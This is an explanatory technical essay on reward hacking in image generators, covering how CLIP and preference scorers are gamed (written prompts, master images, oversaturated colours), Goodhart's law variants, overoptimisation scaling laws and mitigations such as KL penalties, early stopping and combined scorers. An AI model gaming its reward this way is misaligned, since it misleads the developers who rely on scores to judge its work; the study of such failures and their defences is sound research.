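| Training reward | HPS | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Optimising for HPS alone gave the pictures an unnatural, "oily" look and made them match their prompts less closely. Adding CLIP reduced the HPS gain but raised GenEval above its starting value. Since GenEval relies mostly on an object detector rather than CLIP, this is good evidence that the CLIP score contributed something that HPS lacked. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO was less successful for Janus-Pro, because neither scorer reliably penalises distorted structure.

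The evidence therefore supports using better scorers, but no scorer in these experiments was shown to be immune to gaming. A better scorer lets developers optimise a generator further before the faults outweigh the gains.

### Rewards in recent image models

Most of the recent training methods that Hong and colleagues list combine several rewards:

| Method | Rewards |
|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | HPS and CLIP |
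| Flow-GRPO | GenEval and PickScore |
| T2I-R1 | HPS, Grounding DINO, a question-answering model and the fine-tuned judge |
| AR-GRPO | HPS, CLIP, an image-quality scorer and a multimodal model that judges realism |

These are research methods, and commercial developers may work differently. In May 2025, Xue and colleagues, several of them at ByteDance, wrote that production models mainly used ReFL and DPO, the latter of which needs no scorer, because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at large scale.

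## How these failures fit Goodhart's law and reward misspecification

As Shekhar and Zhang loosened the constraint on their generator, the reward kept rising, but people liked its images more at first and then less. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. Several mechanisms can produce it, and how much optimisation is safe and how to fix the score depend on which mechanism is responsible.

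### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them with examples. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scores are partly due to something other than the goal. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone won't get the best ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated.

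Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that intervening on one may then fail to affect the other. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party games the proxy for their own purposes.

| Failure | Closest variant | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection keeps a picture that CLIP overrates | Regressional | CLIP's errors are partly systematic, so they are not pure noise |
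| Pixel patterns and master images | Extremal | A patterned picture can look almost identical to an ordinary photograph |
| Over-saturated colours after training on HPS | Extremal | Annotators' taste for colour may mislead within the ordinary range too |
| The prompt written in the picture | Causal | Players of the drawing game did it on purpose, which is adversarial |
| A master image uploaded to push an advertisement up a search engine | Adversarial | Good fit |
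| Swapped colours or positions | Regressional, loosely | The score hardly changes, so optimisation has little to exploit |
| A car added for "a street with no cars" | None | The score and the target disagree before any optimisation begins |

Written words are a clear example of the causal case. People label jars of honey "honey", so the word and the food tend to appear together in web photographs. But the label doesn't cause the honey to be there, so when a generator adds the word to an image, the word is no longer good evidence that the image shows honey.

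The term "adversarial image" is misleading here, because a program that searches for one has no purposes of its own. The variants of Goodhart's law also overlap. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look alike in their experiments.

### What a noisy score can gain

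The regressional case has simple mathematics. Suppose that a picture's score U is its true match V plus an independent error X,

U = V + X,

and that both follow normal distributions around zero. Let V have a variance of 1 and X a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its correlation with true match is 0.5. For a picture with score u, the expected true match in Gao and colleagues' formula is

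E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u / 4.

The best of 256 pictures scores about 2.8 standard deviations, or 5.6 points, above average. Its expected true match is 5.6 / 4 = 1.4, half of the 2.8 that selecting with a perfect scorer would give. The other 4.2 points of its score are error. Adding candidates still improves the true match, at half the rate it would with a perfect scorer, so errors of this kind never make further selection harmful.

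The result can change if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail compared with that of the true value, then as we select for ever higher scores, the average true value of the selected items eventually returns to what it was without selection.

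To see this in the example, keep V as it was and let the error exceed x with probability 8/x³, for any x from 2 upwards. Its variance is again 3, so the correlation with true match is still 0.5. (Its average is 3 instead of 0, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which picture wins.)

| Candidates | Gain in true match with normal error | Gain with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
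| 16 | 0.9 | about 0.7 |
| 256 | 1.4 | about 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 1.8 | about 0.1 |

A true match above 4 is about 43 times rarer than one above 3, but an error above 13 is only about 1.3 times rarer than one above 12. Very high scores therefore come almost entirely from very large errors on pictures of ordinary quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this a strong Goodhart's law, in which, among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower true values. When errors are normally distributed, it finds only a very weak version of the law.

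Keeping the generator close to the original does not solve the problem. Suppose training raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from 8 in a billion to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats because the generator behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If training instead produces an error above a million once in every million pictures, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is even smaller. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, the average can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

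CLIP similarity is a cosine and can't exceed 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and the limiting result for heavy-tailed errors doesn't apply. An image can still score far above the average, though. If a prompt's pictures average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a master image that scores 0.55 is more than 13 standard deviations above that average.

Whether selection finds such pictures depends on how often the generator makes them by chance. Kwa and colleagues studied this question in reward models that score text. One model's rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. The team also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. An image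 generator probably also makes master images so rarely that selection never finds them. This reassuring result doesn't extend to gradient search, which looks for them directly.

### When errors depend on the picture

The objection to this arithmetic is that a scorer's errors are not independent of the true match. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice. Their result about the KL divergence doesn't require independence, but their proof that light-tailed errors permit good outcomes does.

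If CLIP's errors are independent of how well a picture truly matches its prompt, selection also can't push the average true match below its starting value, because a picture with a better true match has at least as good a chance of reaching any required score. Yet Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo collapsed when Ba and colleagues trained it on plain CLIP similarity. Training is not the same as selection, but selection alone could not produce such a decline if the errors were independent.

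CLIP's errors depend on the image. A canvas with only the prompt written on it is a poor match for what the prompt describes, but CLIP scores it much too high, so a search for high scores finds images that match badly.

Making a scorer more accurate can remove the benefit of strong selection. Suppose that true match is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for pictures within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. The highest scores then go to mediocre pictures with large errors, and the true match of the winners levels off at 1 standard deviation above average. If the scorer had made the same errors on every picture, true match would have kept rising with n. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formalisation that does not assume error is independent of true match.

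### Which proxies are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, left error distributions aside and asked whether improving the proxy could ever make the true reward worse. Their definition concerns policies, which are rules for acting. For images, a policy is a generator, described by the probability it gives to each picture it might make. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average reward of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

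J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A reward that is the same for every policy is trivially unhackable, since no change of policy can increase it.

The main result is that, when all policies are available, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. Excluding policies with a low proxy reward does not change this, because the result holds for any set that contains a continuous region of policies, however small.

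The condition is so strict because average rewards depend on the size of the differences between pictures' rewards as well as their order. Suppose that a polished drawing, a rough drawing and a blank canvas have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.2 and 0. A generator that always makes the rough drawing averages 0.5 in true value and 0.2 in score. One that makes the polished drawing 30% of the time and a blank canvas otherwise averages 0.3 on both. Switching from the first generator to the second raises the score and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable even though it ranks all three pictures correctly.

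With a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it counts only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. For a proxy to be unhackable, what it omits must not be able to outweigh what it counts.

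Choosing one picture from a fixed batch is a finite choice, and a score is safe for it if a higher score never means a worse picture. A score that gave the correct cube picture and its colour swap exactly 0.30 each, and ranked everything else correctly, would meet this condition, though it would sometimes fail to improve the colours. CLIP doesn't meet it, since a picture of the prompt written out as text can outscore a good drawing.

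Almost every practical proxy is hackable by this definition, so knowing that a proxy is hackable is little help in predicting how much harm to expect. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

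*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that is more useful for image generation. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the original generator. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference on the true reward. At the strength judges liked best, CLIP guidance in GLIDE did not do worse than the reference, since judges preferred its pictures to unguided ones. The collapsed Stable Diffusion model did do worse, if GenEval is a fair stand-in for the true reward. Strictly, the definition applies only at the maximum CLIP score, which neither run reached.

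### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers need many measurements of the true reward to find out when optimisation turns harmful, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons between texts, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

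With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. The score is back at its starting value at d = 4, or 16 nats.

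The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula also predicted results well in tests with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection, both to improve the texts and to make them worse, so the same divergence in nats doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

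Gao and colleagues connect the curves to the four variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can slow the gain but can't reverse it. They therefore attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and the downturn, which β governs, mostly to extremal Goodhart. They also allow that independent errors can cause a downturn, as the heavy-tailed example shows.

Later work on language models extends the picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Dropping the scorer, as Diffusion-DPO does for images, therefore may not remove overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that performance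 grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes a level set by ln M, further optimisation stops paying. Because the limit depends on a logarithm, doubling the data raises it only a little.

The image experiments by Shekhar and Zhang, Kim and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues come close to such a curve, but none of them fits a formula of this kind to human judgements of CLIP-optimised pictures. The constants from language models can't be reused for CLIP, because α and β change with the scorer. A direct test for CLIP would be fairly easy, because the divergence of best-of-n selection can be calculated from n, and researchers would only need people to rate the top-scoring images from pools of increasing size.

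### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the downturn with geometry. The paper describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For a generator that can make only three pictures, this is three probabilities that add up to 1, which is a point in a triangle. The average reward is a linear function on that triangle, so each reward has a direction in which its average rises fastest.

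Suppose the pictures have these values:

| Picture | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good drawing | 5 | 4 |
| Written prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Unrelated picture | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the averages gives (3, −1, −2) for the true value and (1, 2, −3) for the score. The cosine between these vectors is 7 / 14 = 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. This cosine is also the correlation between the score and the true value across the three pictures, so the correlation is 0.5, as in the normal and heavy-tailed examples.

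If all three pictures start out equally likely, the average true value is 2. Moving in the direction that raises the score fastest makes the good drawing and the written prompt more likely and the unrelated picture less likely. When the unrelated picture's probability reaches zero, the probability is 4/9 for the good drawing and 5/9 for the written prompt, and the average true value has risen to 25/9, or about 2.8.

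The generator has now reached an edge of the triangle. It can raise the score further only by replacing good drawings with written prompts, which lowers true value until it reaches 1 at the end of the edge. The boundary causes this fall because it forces optimisation to change direction, and the new direction can lead away from the target.

If an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards is known, the team's stopping rule can prevent this. Optimisation should stop as soon as

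(gain in average score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the score's direction).

Here the length is √14 ≈ 3.74 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the threshold is 3.24. Inside the triangle, the score rises by 3.74 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so the run continues. Along the edge it rises by only 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the run stops where the path turns onto the edge, and the true reward is highest there. This example has one turn, but a realistic space has many boundaries, and the true reward could start to fall at any of them.

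Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops when any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

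The rule is hard to apply to CLIP because nobody knows θ. A researcher could estimate how well CLIP agrees with people on ordinary pictures, but θ depends on every picture the optimiser could make, including master images and other pictures that no rater has seen. A bound on θ that is too small can do as much damage as unrestrained optimisation.

### An inaccurate scorer and a wrong target

The four variants of Goodhart's law describe how optimisation exposes a flaw, but two flaws of the same variant may need different repairs. Gao and colleagues distinguish a mismatch between the reward model and its training labels from a mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their experiment measured only the first, because they defined the gold model's judgement as correct.

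For CLIP, the equivalent of a perfect reward model is an ideal score that ranks pictures by how likely people on the web would be to caption them with the prompt. Adding an invisible pixel pattern to a photograph of a dog doesn't make people more likely to caption it "a photo of a cat". CLIP's score for that caption rises, so CLIP misestimates how likely the caption is, which is what it was trained to estimate. The white card that reads "honey" is a different kind of failure, because even an ideal CLIP would score it above an unlabelled jar of honey. That score would be right about captions, but a user who wants a picture of honey has not asked for the picture most likely to have that caption.

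The written-word case is reward misspecification in the strict sense, because it would remain even if the measurement were perfect. Many writers use the term more broadly. Kwa and colleagues, for example, include any error in the learned reward, whether from human bias or too little data. Under that usage the pixel case also counts, since the program optimises the network's actual output. The narrower usage is more helpful for choosing a fix.

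A scorer that misestimates the quantity it was trained to measure needs better training on the images that fool it, as CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM provide. More accurate training on the same web captions would not stop a scorer from rewarding the honey card. To prevent that, the developer has to change what the score measures, for example by muting the attention heads that carry information about text in the image, or by training on people's judgements of whether an image shows what the prompt names.

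Some failures combine an error in the score with a misspecified target. CLIP responds more strongly to the "iPod" note on an apple than an ideal score would, so its response is partly an error. Poor composition is also an error, but more data of the same kind would correct it very slowly because the training loss hardly penalises it. A generator can exploit even a preference scorer that accurately reproduces annotators' average taste for colour, because the scorer has the wrong target.

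A score can also have the wrong target because it leaves something out, such as realism. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising such a proxy drives each feature it ignores to its lowest possible value if every improvement uses up a limited resource. Neth examines this theorem in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper. Hong and colleagues' result looks like a mild case of this effect. Training on an object detector's score lowered the predicted aesthetics and quality of their pictures.

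Neth points out that the theorem does not show that the true value must fall. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, where neither x nor y can go below zero. Maximising the proxy gives a true value of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but better than starting at (2, 2), with a value of 4. The true value can't fall further because y can't go below zero. In image generation, selecting from the original generator's outputs sets a similar limit, since the chosen picture can't be less realistic than the generator's worst output. A search over raw pixels has almost no lower limit on realism.

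### Sampling from what a model has learned, or maximising a score

Some writers on AI risk have used image generators to argue about AI systems in general. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) uses them to answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile, meaning that a machine that lacked just one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, might prefer a future in which one pleasant moment repeats forever. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators don't leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected faces from a website of generated portraits, all normal, and said that almost none on the site were obviously malformed. She suggested that if AI learns human values as well as it has learned faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to live with.

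Critics answered that a face generator samples typical examples from a learned distribution, whereas a system meant to outperform its examples has to search for high-scoring outcomes, and the picture a face detector scores highest is not a face. Defenders of the analogy replied that nobody generates faces by maximizing a detector's score. Diffusion models combine a learned distribution with guidance, and stronger guidance often gives better pictures. The critics countered that this works because faces are typical of the training data. They predicted that guidance would work poorly for producing good faces from a generator trained on every kind of image except faces.

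Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small error. If a score is within ε of the true value for every possible outcome, the outcome with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can be overrated by at most ε and the best one underrated by at most ε. Such errors are harmless when ε is small, as Grace supposes. CLIP's errors are small on most photographs but very large on a few strange images, and maximising the score leads to those images.

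The CLIP experiments support the critics on maximisation. When CLIPDraw optimised its drawings for CLIP similarity without using distorted copies, other models could not recognise them. When CLIP was used only to choose among DALL-E's finished pictures, people saw a better match to the prompt. Even with the same family of scorers, the results depended heavily on how far the search could move from pictures that a generator had learned to make. But the experiments also support Grace on learning, because generators such as DALL-E had learned a great deal about how things look without anyone writing it down.

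Neither result shows what future AI systems will be like. Some may mostly imitate good examples, while others may search hard for high scores, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty falls between the two. People are excellent at judging whether a picture shows a face, but much less reliable at judging whether a complicated plan will turn out well. A system could therefore learn their judgements perfectly and still inherit their mistakes.

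The image cases are also limited as evidence about deception. VQGAN-CLIP does not plan, and it does not know that CLIP scores its images or what the user wants, so its failures give no direct evidence about a system that understands how people evaluate it. Gao and colleagues noted the same limitation in their language models, which they considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

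## Limiting the optimisation and checking the result

A developer who can't repair a scorer can still limit how far a generator is optimised against it. The most common way is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original one.

### The KL-penalised objective

For a given prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the original generator makes picture x, and p(x) the probability after optimisation. The objective is

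(average of r(x) under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀),

where r is the reward and β sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. To find the best p, define

p\*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β ln[p\*(x) / p₀(x)] + β ln Z. The KL divergence is the average of ln[p(x) / p₀(x)] under p, so when we put this expression for r into the objective, p₀ cancels and leaves

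β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is p = p\*, the original distribution with every picture weighted by exp(reward / β). Zhou and colleagues derive the target of their image editor in the same way, with an extra term that lowers the weight of pictures far from the one being edited.

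A picture that the original generator never makes still has zero probability, whatever its score. For other pictures, the result depends on how the gain in score compares with the picture's rarity. Suppose ordinary pictures for a prompt score 0.28, and a picture with the prompt written across it scores 0.34 but is 1,000 times rarer. With β = 0.02, the extra 0.06 multiplies its relative probability by e³, or about 20, so it is still about 50 times rarer. With β = 0.005, the factor is e¹², or about 163,000, so the picture with the written prompt becomes about 163 times as common as ordinary ones.

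A score advantage of Δr outweighs a rarity of one in N once Δr exceeds β ln N, so making a fault a thousand times rarer raises the required advantage by only 6.9β. Developers choose β by trial because nobody knows in advance how rare the worst faults are.

The penalty also applies to changes that people want. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium puts objects in the requested positions in 24% of GenEval's tests. Making the right position certain would incur a penalty of at least ln(1 / 0.24), or 1.4 nats, even if nothing else about the pictures changed.

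### Fine-tuning with and without the penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, measured the penalty's effect by training that model on three rewards, each with and without it. The model uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ, so the team added randomness to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. Each step then draws from a normal distribution, and its contribution to the divergence is

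‖μ_new − μ_original‖² / (2 × variance),

where the two μ's are the averages that the new and original models predict for the next image.

The three rewards were GenEval's, PickScore, and a comparison of the lettering in a picture with the words requested in the prompt. The team set β to 0.04 for the GenEval and lettering rewards and to 0.01 for PickScore. It then scored pictures for a separate set of prompts with several other models, including DeQA, which grades technical image quality.

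| Training reward | Penalty? | Result on that reward's own task | DeQA | Predicted aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, lettering 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
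| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The penalty prevented most of the damage and barely reduced the reward, although the runs took longer to reach the same level. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional gaming on certain prompts.

Without the penalty, the pictures in the PickScore runs converged on a single style, and different random starts gave nearly identical results. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied. The table does not show this loss of variety. The other scorers rated the near-identical pictures highly, which the team attributes to those scorers' overlap with PickScore. A scorer that looks at one picture at a time also cannot detect a lack of variety across pictures.

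Some of the GenEval gain carried over to new cases. The penalised model, trained on 60 types of object, scored 0.90 on 20 other types, compared with 0.64 for the original. It had trained on prompts for two to four objects, and its success rate on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. A model that had only learned tricks for particular objects would probably not have improved this much.

A weaker penalty can be enough when several rewards already counteract one another. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) describes training a nine-billion-parameter FLUX model on a newer version of GenEval together with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2. A penalty weight β of 0.001 reduced early gaming of the secondary rewards and improved the final GenEval result, without lowering any of the final rewards.

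The penalty does not correct GRPO's habit of magnifying tiny score differences within a group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, changed that part of the method. If d is a picture's reward minus the group average, they replace the usual adjusted reward with

sign(d) × |d|^(1 + γ),

and scale the results by the spread of the whole batch instead of the spread for each prompt. With γ = 1, a difference ten times smaller would get a hundredth of the weight. FLUX scored 0.67 on GenEval after this training and 0.54 after DanceGRPO. The untrained model scores about 0.66, so the change mainly prevented harm. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51.

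### Early-training bias

Reinforcement learning can overfit to early training experience, a tendency known as primacy bias. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for this bias in their own method, TDPO. DDPO gives every denoising step the finished picture's reward, whereas TDPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate a separate reward for each step. The critic consists of five small layers on top of the scorer's encoder.

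The team divided the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose output stays at zero. Earlier reinforcement learning research had found that dormant neurons hold back learning and that resetting them to fresh starting values helps. In this study, resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse, while resetting the active ones every ten rounds of training reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active neurons carry the early bias and the dormant ones act as a restraint. They did not examine what individual neurons had learned, so this explanation is less certain than the effect of the resets.

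The team tested TDPO-R, the version with resets, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three rewards, one at a time. For each run, they also scored the pictures with a model not used in the training. At the same training reward, TDPO-R's pictures generally scored higher on this second model than those from DDPO or AlignProp. In the runs on predicted aesthetics, resetting neurons also worked better than adding a KL penalty to TDPO, though a different penalty strength might have changed that.

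The sample pictures support this. When every method had a predicted aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp painted all the animals in one style, and DDPO gave them similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO-R's pictures varied more. It also needed fewer scored pictures than DDPO to reach a given reward. The team reports the comparisons as curves, without human ratings.

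### Restricting a search at sampling time

A search over a generator's starting noise needs a different restraint, because the generator itself doesn't change. ReNO and a similar method, DNO (direct noise optimisation), penalise noise that the generator would be unlikely to receive. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that this isn't enough, since a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Their method penalises changes in the distribution of pictures instead. It minimises

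−r(x₀) + β × average of Σₜ σₜ² ( ‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖² ),

where z₀ is the original noise, z the optimised noise, σₜ² the variance at step t, and s the diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of ln p(x). The sum stands in for the KL divergence, which is too hard to compute for images. It is a rough substitute, since it can fall below zero and a true divergence can't.

The team optimised predicted aesthetics for 45 animal prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5:

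| Method | Predicted aesthetics | CLIP score × 100 | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.37 | – | 0.04 |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 5 |

DNO got by far the highest rating, but when prompted for a fly, it made an attractive picture with no fly in it. In a user study, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons. The figure was only 55.75% with a larger generator, SDXL, and HPSv2 as the reward.

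MIRA avoided gaming partly by optimising very little. It raised the aesthetic rating by 0.28, while choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods equal time, GPT-4o chose MIRA's picture for 53% of the prompts, which is close to chance. For a reward like this one, best-of-n selection seems about as good and is much simpler.

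MIRA is more useful for rewards that ordinary pictures rarely satisfy. When the team rewarded dark pictures, DNO produced almost completely black images and left out the white cat that one prompt asked for. MIRA kept more of the requested content, and GPT-4o chose its images over those from best-of-50 selection for 80% of the prompts.

### A limit for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace some gaming to the use of one target for all prompts. They scored 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed considerably from prompt to prompt. Many fine-tuning methods nevertheless minimise

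C − Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(x),

where the Rₖ are the rewards, the wₖ their weights, and C a constant shared by all prompts. If no good picture for a prompt can score as high as C, further training may raise the reward only by adding faults. The value of C can't be the cause in itself, because changing it leaves the gradient the same. The trouble is that the formula has no point, for any prompt, at which the training should stop pushing.

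Ba and colleagues set such a point before training. They generate 50 pictures for each prompt and find the Pareto front, the pictures that no other picture beats on one scorer without losing on another. Suppose three pictures have CLIP and HPS scores of (0.30, 0.26), (0.33, 0.24) and (0.29, 0.25). The third scores lower than the first on both, so only the first two are on the front.

During training, the program moves the scores of worse pictures towards the front. It chooses where each picture's scores should move by optimal transport, which here matches two sets of points so that the total squared distance between matched points is as small as possible. The generator thus learns to make routinely what it used to make only occasionally, and nothing at this stage rewards it for going beyond that.

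The method also has GPT-4o inspect the pictures at fixed intervals for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the responsible scorer, returns to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the generator), and continues training with the remaining scorers. New pictures can then move the front upwards. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. In the experiments, the remaining scorers were ICT and HP, both from the team's earlier work, while CLIP and HPS counted as weak.

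Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method over the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in 76% of comparisons, over training on a weighted sum of all four scorers in 80%, and over training on HP alone in 61%. Computing the fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

The limits probably account for only part of this success. The full method improved 17.1% of pictures on all four scorers at once. A simpler version that kept the limits for each prompt but left out optimal transport improved 13.7%, and the best weighted sum without such limits improved 13.4%.

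### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping ends a run before the faults outweigh the gains. It costs nothing in computation, but the reward can't show when to stop because it usually keeps rising. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked all four scorers:

| Training step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
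| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept nearly half of the CLIP gain with almost no loss on HPS or HP. A developer who watched only ICT would have continued, because ICT also measures how well a picture matches its text and rose along with CLIP. The decision to stop has to be based on a scorer that responds to different properties than CLIP does.

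A fall in another scorer's score isn't always a reason to stop optimising. When Zhou and colleagues optimised edits for ImageReward at a moderate reward strength, scores from other scorers recovered or stayed high as the run went on. At the highest strength, ImageReward levelled off while HPSv2, CLIPScore and predicted aesthetics all got worse. These results are averages over only three pictures, but they suggest judging by the trend over several checkpoints rather than by a single fall.

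Many teams inspect the images themselves. Black and colleagues picked their final checkpoints by hand, but Zhang and colleagues object that this doesn't scale. The GPT-4o check automates the inspection for $0.015 each time. Karwowski and colleagues' theoretical stopping rule would need no inspection, but nobody can yet apply it to CLIP.

Early stopping also cannot fully replace a KL penalty. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, runs with the penalty reached the same high reward as runs without it and produced better pictures. Stopping sooner would have given up some of the reward. Early stopping applies the same stopping point to every prompt, although some prompts reach their limit long before others.

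### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. If each of k scorers has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × [ ρ + (1 − ρ) / k ].

In the earlier example of a noisy score, true match had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, and choosing the highest-scoring of 256 pictures raised true match by 1.4. Averaging four such scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.75 and increases the gain to 2.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 2.55 and the gain is 1.5, so the three extra scorers add very little.

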